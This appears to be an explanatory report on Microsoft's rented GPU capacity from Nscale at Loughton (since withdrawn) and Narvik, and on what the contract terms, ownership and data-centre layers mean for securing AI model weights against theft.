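# Microsoft as a Tenant in Nscale Data Centres at Loughton and Narvik: Access, Administrator Rights and the Security of Model Weights

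## What is a data centre tenant, and where do a model's weights sit?

A data centre is a building that houses large numbers of computers and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. A data centre tenant is a company that runs its computing in a data centre, or on machines inside one, that it does not own. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to become a tenant at two sites planned by the British company Nscale, at Loughton in England and Narvik in Norway. It has since withdrawn from Loughton and enlarged its agreement for Narvik. "Landlord" and "tenant" are shorthand for Nscale and Microsoft, whose contracts are not fully public and may not be leases. The arrangement matters for security because a company that serves an AI model from rented premises has to put a working copy of the model there.

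### Microsoft, Nscale and the neoclouds

Microsoft rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet through its Azure business. Microsoft is a hyperscaler, as are Amazon and Google, meaning that it runs a very large cloud across many data centres and takes on almost any kind of computing work. Nscale belongs to a younger group, the neoclouds, which mainly rent out large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. When it announced an expanded contract with Microsoft, Nscale (2025) described itself as a "vertically integrated AI cloud provider" with both owned and colocated data centres.

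TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* says hyperscalers rent from much smaller companies because the AI boom created physical and supply-chain bottlenecks. The American Bazaar reported that neoclouds had already secured electricity and chips when Microsoft was struggling to bring enough capacity online, and quoted Microsoft's cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, describing the company as in "land-grab mode". Renting also frees Microsoft's own buildings for paying customers. Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft took capacity from Nebius, another neocloud, for its internal teams working on language models and a consumer assistant. Nscale said the chips planned for Loughton would instead power Azure services.

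Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025) reported that Microsoft had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds by early November 2025. It cited unnamed people familiar with the deal as saying that about $23 billion of this, the largest share, was going to Nscale. The American Bazaar had earlier put the total at $33 billion. In the one case where a filing gives the terms, the commitment is firm. Nebius disclosed in April 2026 that Microsoft must pay it up to about $17.4 billion over five years however little of the capacity it uses, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026).

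The $60 billion figure appears to be the latest public total for neoclouds alone. Later figures measure data centre leases. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put Microsoft's additional leases at nearly $50 billion in a single quarter, and The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) reported $130 billion that July. Neither figure can simply replace the $60 billion total or be added to it.

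Nscale's $23 billion figure is probably out of date too. It predates the April 2026 enlargement at Narvik and Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton, which Dina reported in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (2026). Microsoft also turned down a further 700 megawatts at Nscale's Texas campus but kept its existing agreement there, according to a Reuters story relayed in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports*. On 5 November 2026, the day of that article, Nscale corrected its year-old announcement and disowned its statement that Microsoft had an option for 700 megawatts.

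Microsoft may be growing choosier about rented capacity in general. In November 2026 Bloomberg and CNBC reported that it was reviewing its neocloud suppliers, including Nscale, and had not decided which to drop. Microsoft has not confirmed this, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries*. The sum in that title covers three months, which gives some sense of the neocloud contracts' share of Microsoft's spending. The company has also let a contract for Oracle's AI computing lapse, reportedly because the older Nvidia chips no longer met its specifications, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026).

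### Weights, theft and serving

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives good answers, and anyone who copies the finished list can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), puts the size of the leading models in the terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

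Almost all the expense of a model lies in finding its weights. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the finished weights avoids that cost, but still has to learn the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the structure of the weights may reveal, and find machines to run it on. RAND estimated the running cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text.

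Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights, because the thief copies them. The owner still has the original, and SecurityWeek pointed out that a capable intruder could get in, take the weights and leave without altering the file. The owner cannot change the stolen copy as it could a stolen password. Even if it trains a better model, the stolen one still works, without the restrictions and monitoring the owner had placed around it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cited concern Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The worry applies only to models that their developers keep private, because guarding a particular copy gains nothing once the developer has published the weights.

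Serving a model, or inference, means running it to answer users' requests. Software splits the user's text into tokens and converts them into numbers. The GPUs combine these numbers with the weights, layer by layer, to produce one new token at a time, and they have to read all or a large part of the weights for each one. Fetching terabytes from a distant site each time would be far too slow, so the operator loads the weights into the memory of the machines that run the model and normally keeps another copy on nearby storage. A busy service needs many sets of these machines, each with its own copy of the weights.

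Ordinary encryption protects a weights file stored on a disk or travelling through a cable. It does not protect weights in use, because normal processors calculate with unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by keeping data encrypted even during the calculation. RAND includes serving a model through a public interface among the environments in which weights need protection, and warns that an extra, less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. A newly rented site adds at least one copy, whose security depends on who controls its surroundings.

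### The layers of a data centre

The bottom layer of a data centre is the land, the substation and the connection to the grid. The next layer is the building, with its cooling, doors, cameras and guards. The building houses the racks, which are tall cabinets of servers, GPUs and network equipment. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, for instance, is a rack that joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors into one system.

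The next layer is firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware's own chips that starts each component before anything else runs. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can switch the server on and off, monitor it and reinstall its software, whatever state the operating system is in. Above these, the operating system divides one machine's processors and memory among programs. The control plane is the software a cloud operator uses to allocate, configure and monitor thousands of machines at once. The model sits on top, together with the program that runs it.

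Control over a lower layer usually brings some power over the layers above. An engineer who controls the management controller can replace the operating system, and an administrator of the operating system can normally read the memory of the programs running on it, including the weights. The control plane runs on top of operating systems, but its operator also uses it to install and configure them, so its administrators have some power over the layers below it as well as those above.

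Where Microsoft owns the site, it controls everything from the land to the control plane, including what goes into the building and who may touch it. It still buys electricity from a supplier and GPUs, with their firmware, from Nvidia, and it may hire guards or technicians through contractors. The model running there may belong to Microsoft, a customer, or a developer such as OpenAI, whose models Azure sells.

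### Four forms of tenancy

Microsoft told CNBC that it uses its own data centres, leased facilities and third-party partners. The last two cover several kinds of contract, which differ in how much of the stack the landlord controls.

A tenant can lease a whole building, install its own machines and run the site with its own staff. In colocation, the tenant rents space, power and cooling for its own machines, and the landlord runs the building. Under a bare-metal contract, the landlord also supplies the machines, and the tenant rents entire machines and installs its own software. In a managed cloud, the landlord runs the software too, and the tenant buys computing as a service, much as an Azure customer does from Microsoft.

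The table has the same order as the stack, with the land at the bottom, and names the party that normally controls each layer.

| Layer | Leased building | Colocation | Bare metal | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Control plane | Tenant | Tenant | Shared | Landlord |
| Operating system | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant | Usually landlord |
| Firmware and management controllers | Tenant | Tenant | Usually landlord | Landlord |
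| Racks and machines | Tenant | Tenant | Landlord | Landlord |
| Building, cooling and guards | Mostly tenant | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord |
| Land and power | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord |

Real contracts depart from this pattern, most of all in the bare-metal column. A landlord who rents out whole machines needs a way to diagnose faults and to wipe the machines when the tenant leaves, and the management controller is the obvious tool. A tenant the size of Microsoft could bargain for control of it. The control plane is shared for a similar reason. The landlord keeps the software that hands machines over and takes them back, and the tenant runs its own software while it has them. Because Microsoft is itself a cloud company, its customers may see only Azure while another operator's software still runs underneath.

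A tenant's landlord may itself lease the site. *Neoclouds*, an essay on the industry's finances, describes three tiers: a company with land and a power connection, often a former bitcoin miner; a neocloud that leases the site for 10 to 15 years and fills it with GPUs; and a large customer whose payments support the arrangement. Nscale's contract with Microsoft includes a Texas site that Nscale leases from Ionic Digital and Portuguese capacity in the Start Campus data centre at Sines. At sites like these, the people who control entry to the building may work for a company that has a contract with Nscale but not with Microsoft.

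### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a copy of the weights needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 methods of attack and graded security by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand:

- **SL1:** amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- **SL2:** most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
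- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND also listed the minimum measures it thought a system would need at each level, with each list adding to the ones below. For the building, an ordinary commercial cloud data centre is enough at SL1. SL2 adds guards and a visitor log, SL3 adds routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, SL4 adds a ban on devices near the machines that hold the weights, and SL5 adds supervision of everyone who enters. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

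The lists are based on expert judgement, and RAND offered them as guidance, not as a standard for certification. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND addressed its measures to AI organisations. A tenant can carry out only some of them with its own staff and must get the rest from its landlord by contract. RAND recommends that an organisation review its suppliers' security at SL2 and hold them to a security standard commensurate with its own at SL3. A tenant cannot make up for a weak building with excellent software, because RAND found that investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another.

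RAND does not appear to have revised the five levels. It reissued the report in June 2024 with acknowledgments, corrected formatting and an addition to one appendix. A year later, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the report's lead author, Nevo, still treated SL5 as the top of the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) adapted the framework to the know-how behind AI systems, but with a separate set of five "insight security levels". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* also covers the buildings where models run.

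## What did Microsoft agree with Nscale at Loughton and Narvik, and what remains?

Microsoft made two agreements with Nscale in September 2025, one for Loughton and one for Narvik, and only the Narvik agreement remains. Microsoft confirmed in October 2026 that it had pulled out of Loughton before the site opened. At Narvik, it first signed up for about 52,000 GPUs, and in April 2026 it added more than 30,000 of a newer type, which is more than it gave up at Loughton.

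### The Loughton commitment

Nscale plans a large AI data centre in Loughton, a town in Essex just north-east of London. On 16 September, Nscale (2025) announced a commitment with Microsoft for the site. Nscale was to provide 50 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity, expandable to 90 MW, starting with 23,040 Nvidia GB300 GPUs due in the first quarter of 2027. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is 320 racks. The initial 50 MW works out at about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the other equipment.

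The commitment was part of a larger package of up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain. OpenAI's part, called Stargate UK, could have grown to 31,000 GPUs across several sites, and the remaining 4,600 were for a joint project with Nvidia's cloud service. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026). Microsoft has also left Loughton, so the two customers behind more than nine-tenths of the package have paused or withdrawn.

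Nscale gave no price for Microsoft's commitment. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Nscale pledged £2 billion to build and open the site, which it expected to create 250 permanent jobs. It also reports that Microsoft promised to invest $30 billion in Britain between 2025 and 2028, half of it capital expenditure, and counted the Loughton supercomputer as part of that programme. The BBC reported that Microsoft had set aside some of this money for the supercomputer. It is not clear how far the two companies' sums overlap.

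Williams (2026), in *Data center, Microsoft abandons the Nscale project*, reports that the announcement coincided with President Trump's state visit and that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, presented Loughton as the country's largest sovereign AI data centre. "Sovereign" usually means that a country keeps its computing under its own control. The term described Nscale, the British landlord, better than it described Microsoft, the American tenant whose Azure cloud the machines were to run.

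### The grid delay and Microsoft's withdrawal

The site was due to receive electricity by the end of 2026, just in time for the chips. In July, The Next Web reported that the grid could not connect it before its planned opening. On 3 October, Cawley (2026) described a wait of years in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*. On 18 October, the Telegraph reported that Nscale could not expect a connection until the 2030s and that Microsoft had pulled out.

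Microsoft did not comment to the Telegraph and declined to comment when the BBC reported the withdrawal. It confirmed the decision on Monday 19 October, according to *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story carried by BNN Bloomberg. Williams reported that a Microsoft spokesperson also said the decision concerned this one site and the company remained committed to working with Nscale. Nscale called the relationship "strong and long-term" and said the "London-wide grid issue" had no effect on its other contracts.

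The withdrawal is certain, and Nscale has acknowledged a problem with the grid. The date in the 2030s and the claim that the grid delay caused the withdrawal both come from press reports. Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, states the causal claim as fact, but Dina points out that the Telegraph gave no reason for Microsoft's decision.

The grid delay is still the most likely reason Microsoft left Loughton. Microsoft was expecting the chips in early 2027, and its British investment programme runs only to 2028, so a site without power until the 2030s would have been of little use. Microsoft also turned down extra capacity in Texas, so it may have had other motives too. The terms on which it could leave Loughton are not public, and it is unclear whether it paid anything to leave.

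Nscale says it still intends to build at Loughton. It is looking for other sources of power and considering other sites in the UK, but it does not appear to have announced a new main customer. The queue for grid connections is long. Ingham reports that contracted demand rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and that data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, has proposed a fee to keep speculative projects out of this queue. A large data centre would pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when it accepted a connection offer, and would lose the money if it left the queue early. If the fee applied to Loughton at its full 90 MW, Nscale would pay between about £21 million and £64 million, and would get it back once the site had power.

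Microsoft almost certainly never served a model from Loughton, because the GPUs were not due until 2027. There should therefore have been no model weights there to remove. Who would have controlled the machines now matters mainly for whichever company takes Microsoft's place.

### The four-country expansion of October 2025

Loughton was a small part of what Microsoft had agreed with Nscale. In October, Nscale (2025) announced further capacity for Microsoft in Texas and at Sines in Portugal, in addition to the September agreements for Loughton and Narvik. It planned to deliver the chips for Sines from the first quarter of 2026. The Texas site is by far the largest of the four, with about 104,000 GPUs according to the same announcement.

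| Site | GB300 GPUs announced for Microsoft | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, United States | About 104,000 | Microsoft kept the agreement but turned down an expansion |
| Narvik, Norway | About 52,000 | Microsoft added more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs in April 2026 |
| Loughton, England | 23,040 | Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 |
| Sines, Portugal | About 12,600 | The two companies were still working together there in October 2026 |

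These figures add up to about 192,000 GPUs, of which Loughton accounted for 12 per cent and Narvik for 27 per cent. The April addition at Narvik is larger than the loss at Loughton, so Microsoft's total across the four sites is now slightly higher than in October 2025, if the other orders stand.

The Texas expansion that Microsoft turned down would have changed its business with Nscale far more than Loughton did. According to Seglsten, the Financial Times valued the expansion at tens of billions of dollars, and it would have more than doubled the existing Texas contract.

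Nscale's agreements with Microsoft run until 2033 and are worth a combined $44 billion, according to the prospectus Nscale filed in September 2026 for its planned New York share sale, as Ingham reported. The filing came before the news of the withdrawal, so the sum may include Loughton.

Later totals do not show whether it does. Nscale counted about 461,000 active and contracted GPUs for all customers at the end of August, and ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) reported the same figure from a new prospectus in November. Nscale may have left Loughton out of the count from the start, replaced it with other orders, or carried an older figure forward.

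Microsoft has also signed a letter of intent for a campus in West Virginia, according to Dina. Such letters usually leave the main terms to a later contract. Anthropic has since agreed to spend $45 billion on computing from Nscale over six years, and ServerNews links that deal to the same campus. In late September Anthropic used a right to negotiate for a second building there. It is uncertain how much room this leaves for Microsoft.

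### Narvik and the five-year agreement

Narvik is a port in northern Norway, inside the Arctic Circle. In July 2025 Nscale launched Stargate Norway there with OpenAI, the originally intended customer, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company. Nscale set a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026.

On 17 September, Aker (2025) told the Oslo stock exchange that Microsoft had signed a binding five-year customer agreement, worth about $6.2 billion, for computing capacity at Narvik to be delivered in stages from 2026. Aker said that cash from the agreement would help pay for the project's capital expenditure, so the landlord was relying partly on its tenant's payments to finance the site.

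Aker did not say how many chips the contract covered. Nscale gave the figure of about 52,000 GB300 GPUs, or some 720 racks, in an announcement the following month. At that number, the contract price works out to about $24,000 per GPU per year, or $2.70 an hour. This is only a rough guide, because the chips were to arrive in stages and the contract may cover other services.

At the same price, Loughton's 23,040 GPUs would have cost Microsoft about $2.7 billion over five years, around 6 per cent of the $44 billion total. The actual price may well have differed, since the length of the Loughton commitment is unknown and British electricity is expensive. Even at twice this estimate, Nscale would have lost only a modest part of its business with Microsoft.

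The ownership of the Narvik project has changed since Microsoft signed the agreement. At that time, Aker and Nscale planned to hold the project through a joint venture that they had not yet formally set up. In March 2026 they announced that the venture would become part of Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder, according to ITPro. Aker therefore still has a stake in Narvik, but through its shares in Nscale, Microsoft's landlord.

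When Nscale announced the April expansion, it said that it alone would manage the project. By July it had formed Nordscale Operations with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the data centre facilities at Narvik, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. Nordscale is separate from the venture with Aker that signed Microsoft as a customer. Some of the people working around Microsoft's machines may therefore answer to a company that Nscale only partly owns.

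### The April 2026 expansion and OpenAI

On 14 April, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft had expanded its agreement for Narvik. Nscale would add more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs in 2027. Rubin is the generation after the Blackwell chips in the GB300. Nscale said the campus was 230 MW but did not give a price for the expansion.

Microsoft took capacity first meant for OpenAI but did not inherit a contract from it. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed running its work at the campus but had not concluded an agreement with Nscale. A source told CNBC that OpenAI had wanted roughly half of the 230 MW, according to Quartz (2026).

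OpenAI may still use the Narvik site. It told ITPro that it would work with Microsoft "to access compute in Norway", as it already does elsewhere. OpenAI's models could then run on the machines at Narvik under Microsoft's agreement, with no contract between OpenAI and Nscale. OpenAI did not say which Norwegian site it meant or which models it might run.

### Are the 52,000 GPUs still due?

The 30,000 Rubin chips in the April agreement are most probably additional to Microsoft's earlier $6.2 billion commitment at Narvik. Nscale described the agreement as an expansion of the previous deal and said that it "adds" the chips. Bloomberg also called them additional and said that they built on the earlier commitment. In October 2026, when Nscale had every reason to reassure investors about Microsoft, it said that the trouble at Loughton had not affected its other contracts.

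The power supply also suggests that the Rubin GPUs are an addition to the GB300s, not a replacement. At Loughton's rate of 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, 52,000 GB300s would need about 113 MW, almost exactly half of the Narvik campus's 230 MW. The other half, roughly what OpenAI had wanted, would provide up to 3.9 kilowatts for each of the 30,000 Rubin GPUs, which draw more power than their predecessors. If the Rubin GPUs had replaced the GB300s, about half of the campus would have had no announced use.

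This estimate assumes that power is measured in a similar way at both sites, which may not be true. If the estimate is about right, Microsoft has taken nearly the whole campus.

Nscale's borrowing for the project fits the same division. On 11 May, Nscale (2026) announced $790 million for Narvik from four banks and Eksfin, Norway's export finance agency. The arrangement also allows for a second $790 million for a further 115 MW, but the lenders had not committed to provide that money at the time. The further 115 MW is probably the second half of the 230 MW campus, although Nscale could mean an extension beyond it.

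Some doubt remains because neither Nscale's April announcement nor Bloomberg's report of it repeated the figure of 52,000. The two companies could have changed the mix of chips without saying so. Microsoft has a reason to prefer newer ones, since the GB300 will be a generation old by the time the Rubin GPUs arrive.

### What is running at Narvik in late 2026?

Nscale counted about 50,000 active GPUs at seven sites in its November prospectus, according to ServerNews. Its published totals do not show how many are running at Narvik, but 50,000 is fewer than the 52,000 that Microsoft is due there, so Nscale cannot have finished even the first order. It also cannot meet the old Stargate Norway target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026.

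Part of Narvik may nevertheless be in use. On 31 August, Nscale counted 25,000 active GPUs at five sites. It then doubled that number and opened two more sites in about two and a half months. Narvik could be one of the new sites, since Microsoft's agreement provided for the first deliveries in 2026. Seglsten's article of 5 November includes an undated photograph of the campus under construction, but Nscale could have opened one hall while still building the next.

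The Rubin GPUs are less likely to be at Narvik yet. Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system* reports that Nscale switched on its first Vera Rubin NVL72 servers in November, but Nscale did not name the site. It promised the Rubin capacity at Narvik for 2027 and is installing the same system in several countries.

Reports of a delayed Nscale data centre in Norway are not about Narvik. Dina, citing Bloomberg, wrote in October 2026 that Nscale's "flagship site in Norway" was six months late, with only 6.4 of a planned 30 MW running. EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) names the late site as Glomfjord, which is also in northern Norway but much smaller than Narvik.

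ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026) attributes the delay at Glomfjord to causes including a transformer fire, leaks in the cooling system and restrictions by local authorities. These problems may reflect how Nscale manages construction, but they are not evidence that Narvik is late.

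## Is Microsoft renting a building, machines or a computing service?

Microsoft is most likely renting machines at Narvik, in a building that its landlord runs. The price is far too high for space and power alone, and Microsoft's better-documented contracts with other neoclouds include the machines. It is less clear how much of the software Nscale runs. Microsoft probably rents the machines as bare metal and installs its own operating system, but no published clause confirms this.

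The public descriptions of the deals do not make clear exactly what Microsoft is renting. Modern Power Systems reported that the Narvik agreement secures "access to high-performance AI compute capacity". SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote about GPUs that Nscale "plans to operate for Microsoft". *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty* (Lee, 2026) calls the Texas agreement a lease of computing capacity. All three descriptions suggest that Microsoft is renting more than a building, but each could refer to either bare-metal servers or a managed cloud.

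### The Microsoft agreements in Nscale's S-1

On 18 September, Nscale (2026) announced that it had filed an S-1, the document a company must file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, reports from the filing that Microsoft has signed several agreements with Nscale since late 2025. Together they are worth about $43.8 billion and run until 2033. The terms could differ between agreements, so Microsoft might have more control at one site than at another.

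*Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the prospectus contains the terms of Nscale's largest customer contracts. The press has reported mostly the financial terms. It is unclear whether Nscale has told investors who owns the GPUs, what tests a new cluster must pass before Microsoft accepts it, or when Microsoft may leave. Microsoft's rights to audit Nscale and set security rules are also unclear.

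Very little of the contracted capacity is running. According to 金融界, Nscale had $103.4 billion of commitments from all its customers at the end of August, but only $2.6 billion of that was for capacity it had built and was earning money from. Most of the terms, whatever they are, are therefore untested in practice.

Microsoft was well placed to ask for favourable terms. It supplied about 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, 金融界 reports. In the first half of 2026, one customer, which Nscale did not name, supplied 52 per cent. A landlord this dependent on one tenant would find it hard to refuse reasonable security demands, although Microsoft may have cared more about getting the chips quickly.

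Nscale's finances could also affect who controls the machines. EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Nscale, in its amended November filing, estimated a net loss of $1.69 billion for the first nine months of the year and put its debt at $5.52 billion. Lenders often take a claim over the equipment they finance. If Nscale defaulted, its creditors could gain a say over machines that a tenant was still using.

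### What the price includes

Microsoft's original Narvik agreement works out at $23,800 per GPU per year, or $2.72 an hour, if the $6.2 billion pays only for the 52,000 GPUs and each one is available for the full five years. If staged delivery reduced that to an average of four years per GPU for the same total payment, the price would be $3.40 an hour.

Nscale's October 2025 contract for Texas and Portugal gives nearly the same result. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal, Secures Texas Site* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the contract was worth up to $14 billion. For 116,600 GPUs over an assumed five-year term, that is about $24,000 per GPU per year. At the Narvik price, all the GB300s that Nscale announced for Microsoft at the four sites would cost $22.9 billion, close to the $23 billion that Bloomberg Law reported in November 2025. Microsoft seems to have agreed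 to a similar rate at all four sites, so it was probably buying the same kind of product at each.

Microsoft has a similar contract with IREN, a former bitcoin miner. In November 2025 IREN (2025) announced a five-year contract, worth about $9.7 billion, to give Microsoft access to GB300 GPUs at Childress, Texas. The data centres there will support 200 MW of computing equipment. IREN agreed to buy the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion. The tenant, chip and contract length are the same as at Narvik, and the cost of the machines is public, so it is possible to estimate what Microsoft is paying for everything else.

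| Contract | Price per kilowatt per month |
|---|---|
| Narvik, full price | About $910 |
| IREN, full price | About $810 |
| IREN, after subtracting the cost of the machines | About $325 |

The Narvik figure assumes that the 52,000 GPUs need 113 MW, based on the power per GPU that Nscale announced for Loughton. The two companies may also measure megawatts differently.

The $325 left over at IREN has to cover the building, electricity, staff, financing and profit. If IREN priced the contract to make money, colocating the same machines would probably cost Microsoft no more than $325. At Narvik, Microsoft is paying nearly three times that amount.

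Errors in the power estimate are unlikely to explain such a large gap. For the Narvik price to fall to $325, the 52,000 GPUs would have to use about 318 MW, but Nscale puts the whole campus at 230 MW. Microsoft is therefore almost certainly paying for machines as well as space. At IREN's equipment cost per kilowatt, the machines at Narvik would cost about $3.3 billion, just over half the value of the contract.

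The price does not help to distinguish bare metal from a managed cloud. The machines account for so much of the cost that an extra charge for software could easily be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

These figures also do not match the S-1. The $43.8 billion total is about $21 billion more than the estimated price of the GB300s at the four sites. Microsoft's later order of 30,000 Rubin GPUs cannot plausibly explain the whole difference, because each would have to cost nearly six times as much as a GB300. Microsoft may have placed other orders. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE put the number of Microsoft's GB300-generation chips at 300,000, which would explain much of the difference. However, it linked those chips to the $14 billion contract, which is too small to pay for them.

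Loughton makes little difference to this total. Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026) reports that Aker's chief executive called the lost contract minor. Aker is Nscale's largest shareholder and was trying to reassure investors, but the description fits the $2.7 billion estimate for Loughton at Narvik's prices.

### Who owns the buildings and the GPUs?

Nscale probably owns the buildings and the GPUs at Narvik, directly or through subsidiaries. Its $790 million loan was for the Narvik project, and Aker had said Microsoft's payments would help cover the project's capital costs. Neither fact would make much sense if Microsoft were supplying the machines.

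The loan would pay for only about a quarter of the machines at the estimated price, even if Nscale spent none of it on buildings. The rest could come from other loans or from payments by Microsoft. Nscale could also lease GPUs from a finance company, which would own them while Nscale operated them.

The original plan at Narvik separated the buildings from the chips. Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale's *Simplified notification of a concentration* (2025), a filing to Norway's competition authority, listed three companies that the two partners would jointly control: Aker Narvik DC DA, Aker Narvik GPU DA and Aker Narvik JV AS. To judge by their names, the first was to hold the data centre and the second the GPUs. Microsoft could then have rented machines from the GPU company, which would have been a tenant of the data centre company.

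OpenAI was still the intended customer when the partners filed this document on 10 August 2025. That was five weeks before the Microsoft agreement, so it shows how they planned to organise the project but not what Microsoft signed. In March 2026 the partners agreed to fold the joint venture into Nscale, which Nscale confirmed in its April announcement. It is unclear whether the two partnerships still exist, or whether one company now holds both the buildings and the GPUs.

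According to the same filing, customers who rent computing resources over the internet do not need to enter the building, because the provider maintains the equipment. GPU rental works similarly, and the partners cited Nscale's older site at Glomfjord as an example of a data centre built only for GPU rental. If Narvik follows the same model, Nscale's staff or contractors repair the machines that Microsoft uses.

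The evidence of ownership is clearer in Texas. The Energy Mag reports that Ionic Digital will provide colocation at its Cedarvale site for Nscale's hardware, which Nscale will use for the Microsoft contract. The lease covers the site's full 234 MW for ten years. Ionic Digital controls the site, and Microsoft rents the machines there from Nscale.

Dell's part in the arrangement is less certain. When it announced the October 2025 contract, Nscale said only that the work was "in collaboration with Dell Technologies". Dell sells servers to IREN for IREN's own Microsoft contract, so it probably supplies Nscale's machines too. TechInformed reports that an IREN subsidiary is buying the servers and that IREN has guaranteed payment. Nscale may also have put its GPUs in a subsidiary. Nscale has not said whether Dell will maintain the machines after delivery. If Dell does, another company's technicians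 would have a reason to handle them.

### The West Virginia plan

In March 2026 Nscale announced a plan with Microsoft that did include a lease. The plan was for a campus in Mason County, West Virginia, where Nscale would build and operate the data centre and install Vera Rubin NVL72 racks in stages from late 2027. According to the announcement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, the plan combined "an initial multi-year compute services term" with "a long-term data centre lease structure".

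Nscale did not explain how the two parts would fit together. The most natural reading is that Microsoft would rent Nscale's machines first and keep the building for longer, since a building outlasts several generations of GPUs. When the first machines became obsolete, Microsoft could bring in its own, which would give it control of their firmware and management controllers. Alternatively, the lease and the computing service could cover different parts of the campus.

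Aker and Nscale announced a five-year customer agreement for Narvik, and later an expansion, but did not mention a lease with Microsoft. This is some evidence that Microsoft has no lease there, but it is not conclusive because press releases often leave out important terms.

Microsoft does not appear to have signed a final contract for the West Virginia campus. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE called Microsoft the campus's anchor tenant and wrote that it had commissioned 1.35 gigawatts. But The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* still described the arrangement as a letter of intent in September, as did Dina in October.

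The figures in the S-1 support the more cautious description. At Narvik's price per kilowatt, 1.35 gigawatts would cost more than $70 billion over five years, but all of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale total $43.8 billion. Rijo reports that Nscale has no committed financing for Anthropic's project at the campus, so both customers' plans there could still change.

### Microsoft's contracts with Nebius, IREN and CoreWeave

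Microsoft has similar arrangements with three other neoclouds whose shares trade in the United States. Their investor disclosures give a better idea of what Microsoft usually accepts.

The Nebius contract is the best documented. Nebius is providing dedicated GPU capacity in nine stages at its new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. Microsoft is to pay about $6.96 billion of the maximum $17.39 billion price in advance, according to The Energy Mag. These advance payments depend on Nebius installing the GPUs and making them available. Microsoft pays the rest monthly until October 2031.

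Microsoft can claim credits if Nebius misses its delivery dates or fails to keep the service running as promised. Microsoft can also cancel the affected stage without ending the whole contract. Red Hot Cyber reports that either company can terminate the agreement in some cases of insolvency, or if the other commits a serious breach and does not correct it within 60 days.

Nebius (2025) disclosed that the agreement also provides for damages if Nebius delivers late. The two companies' obligations began only when Nebius confirmed that it had the extra financing to build the capacity. The agreement also covers Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure for reorganising an insolvent company, and mentions transferring the contract to a solvent company. Such a transfer might keep a service running, but it could leave the tenant with a landlord whose security it had never examined.

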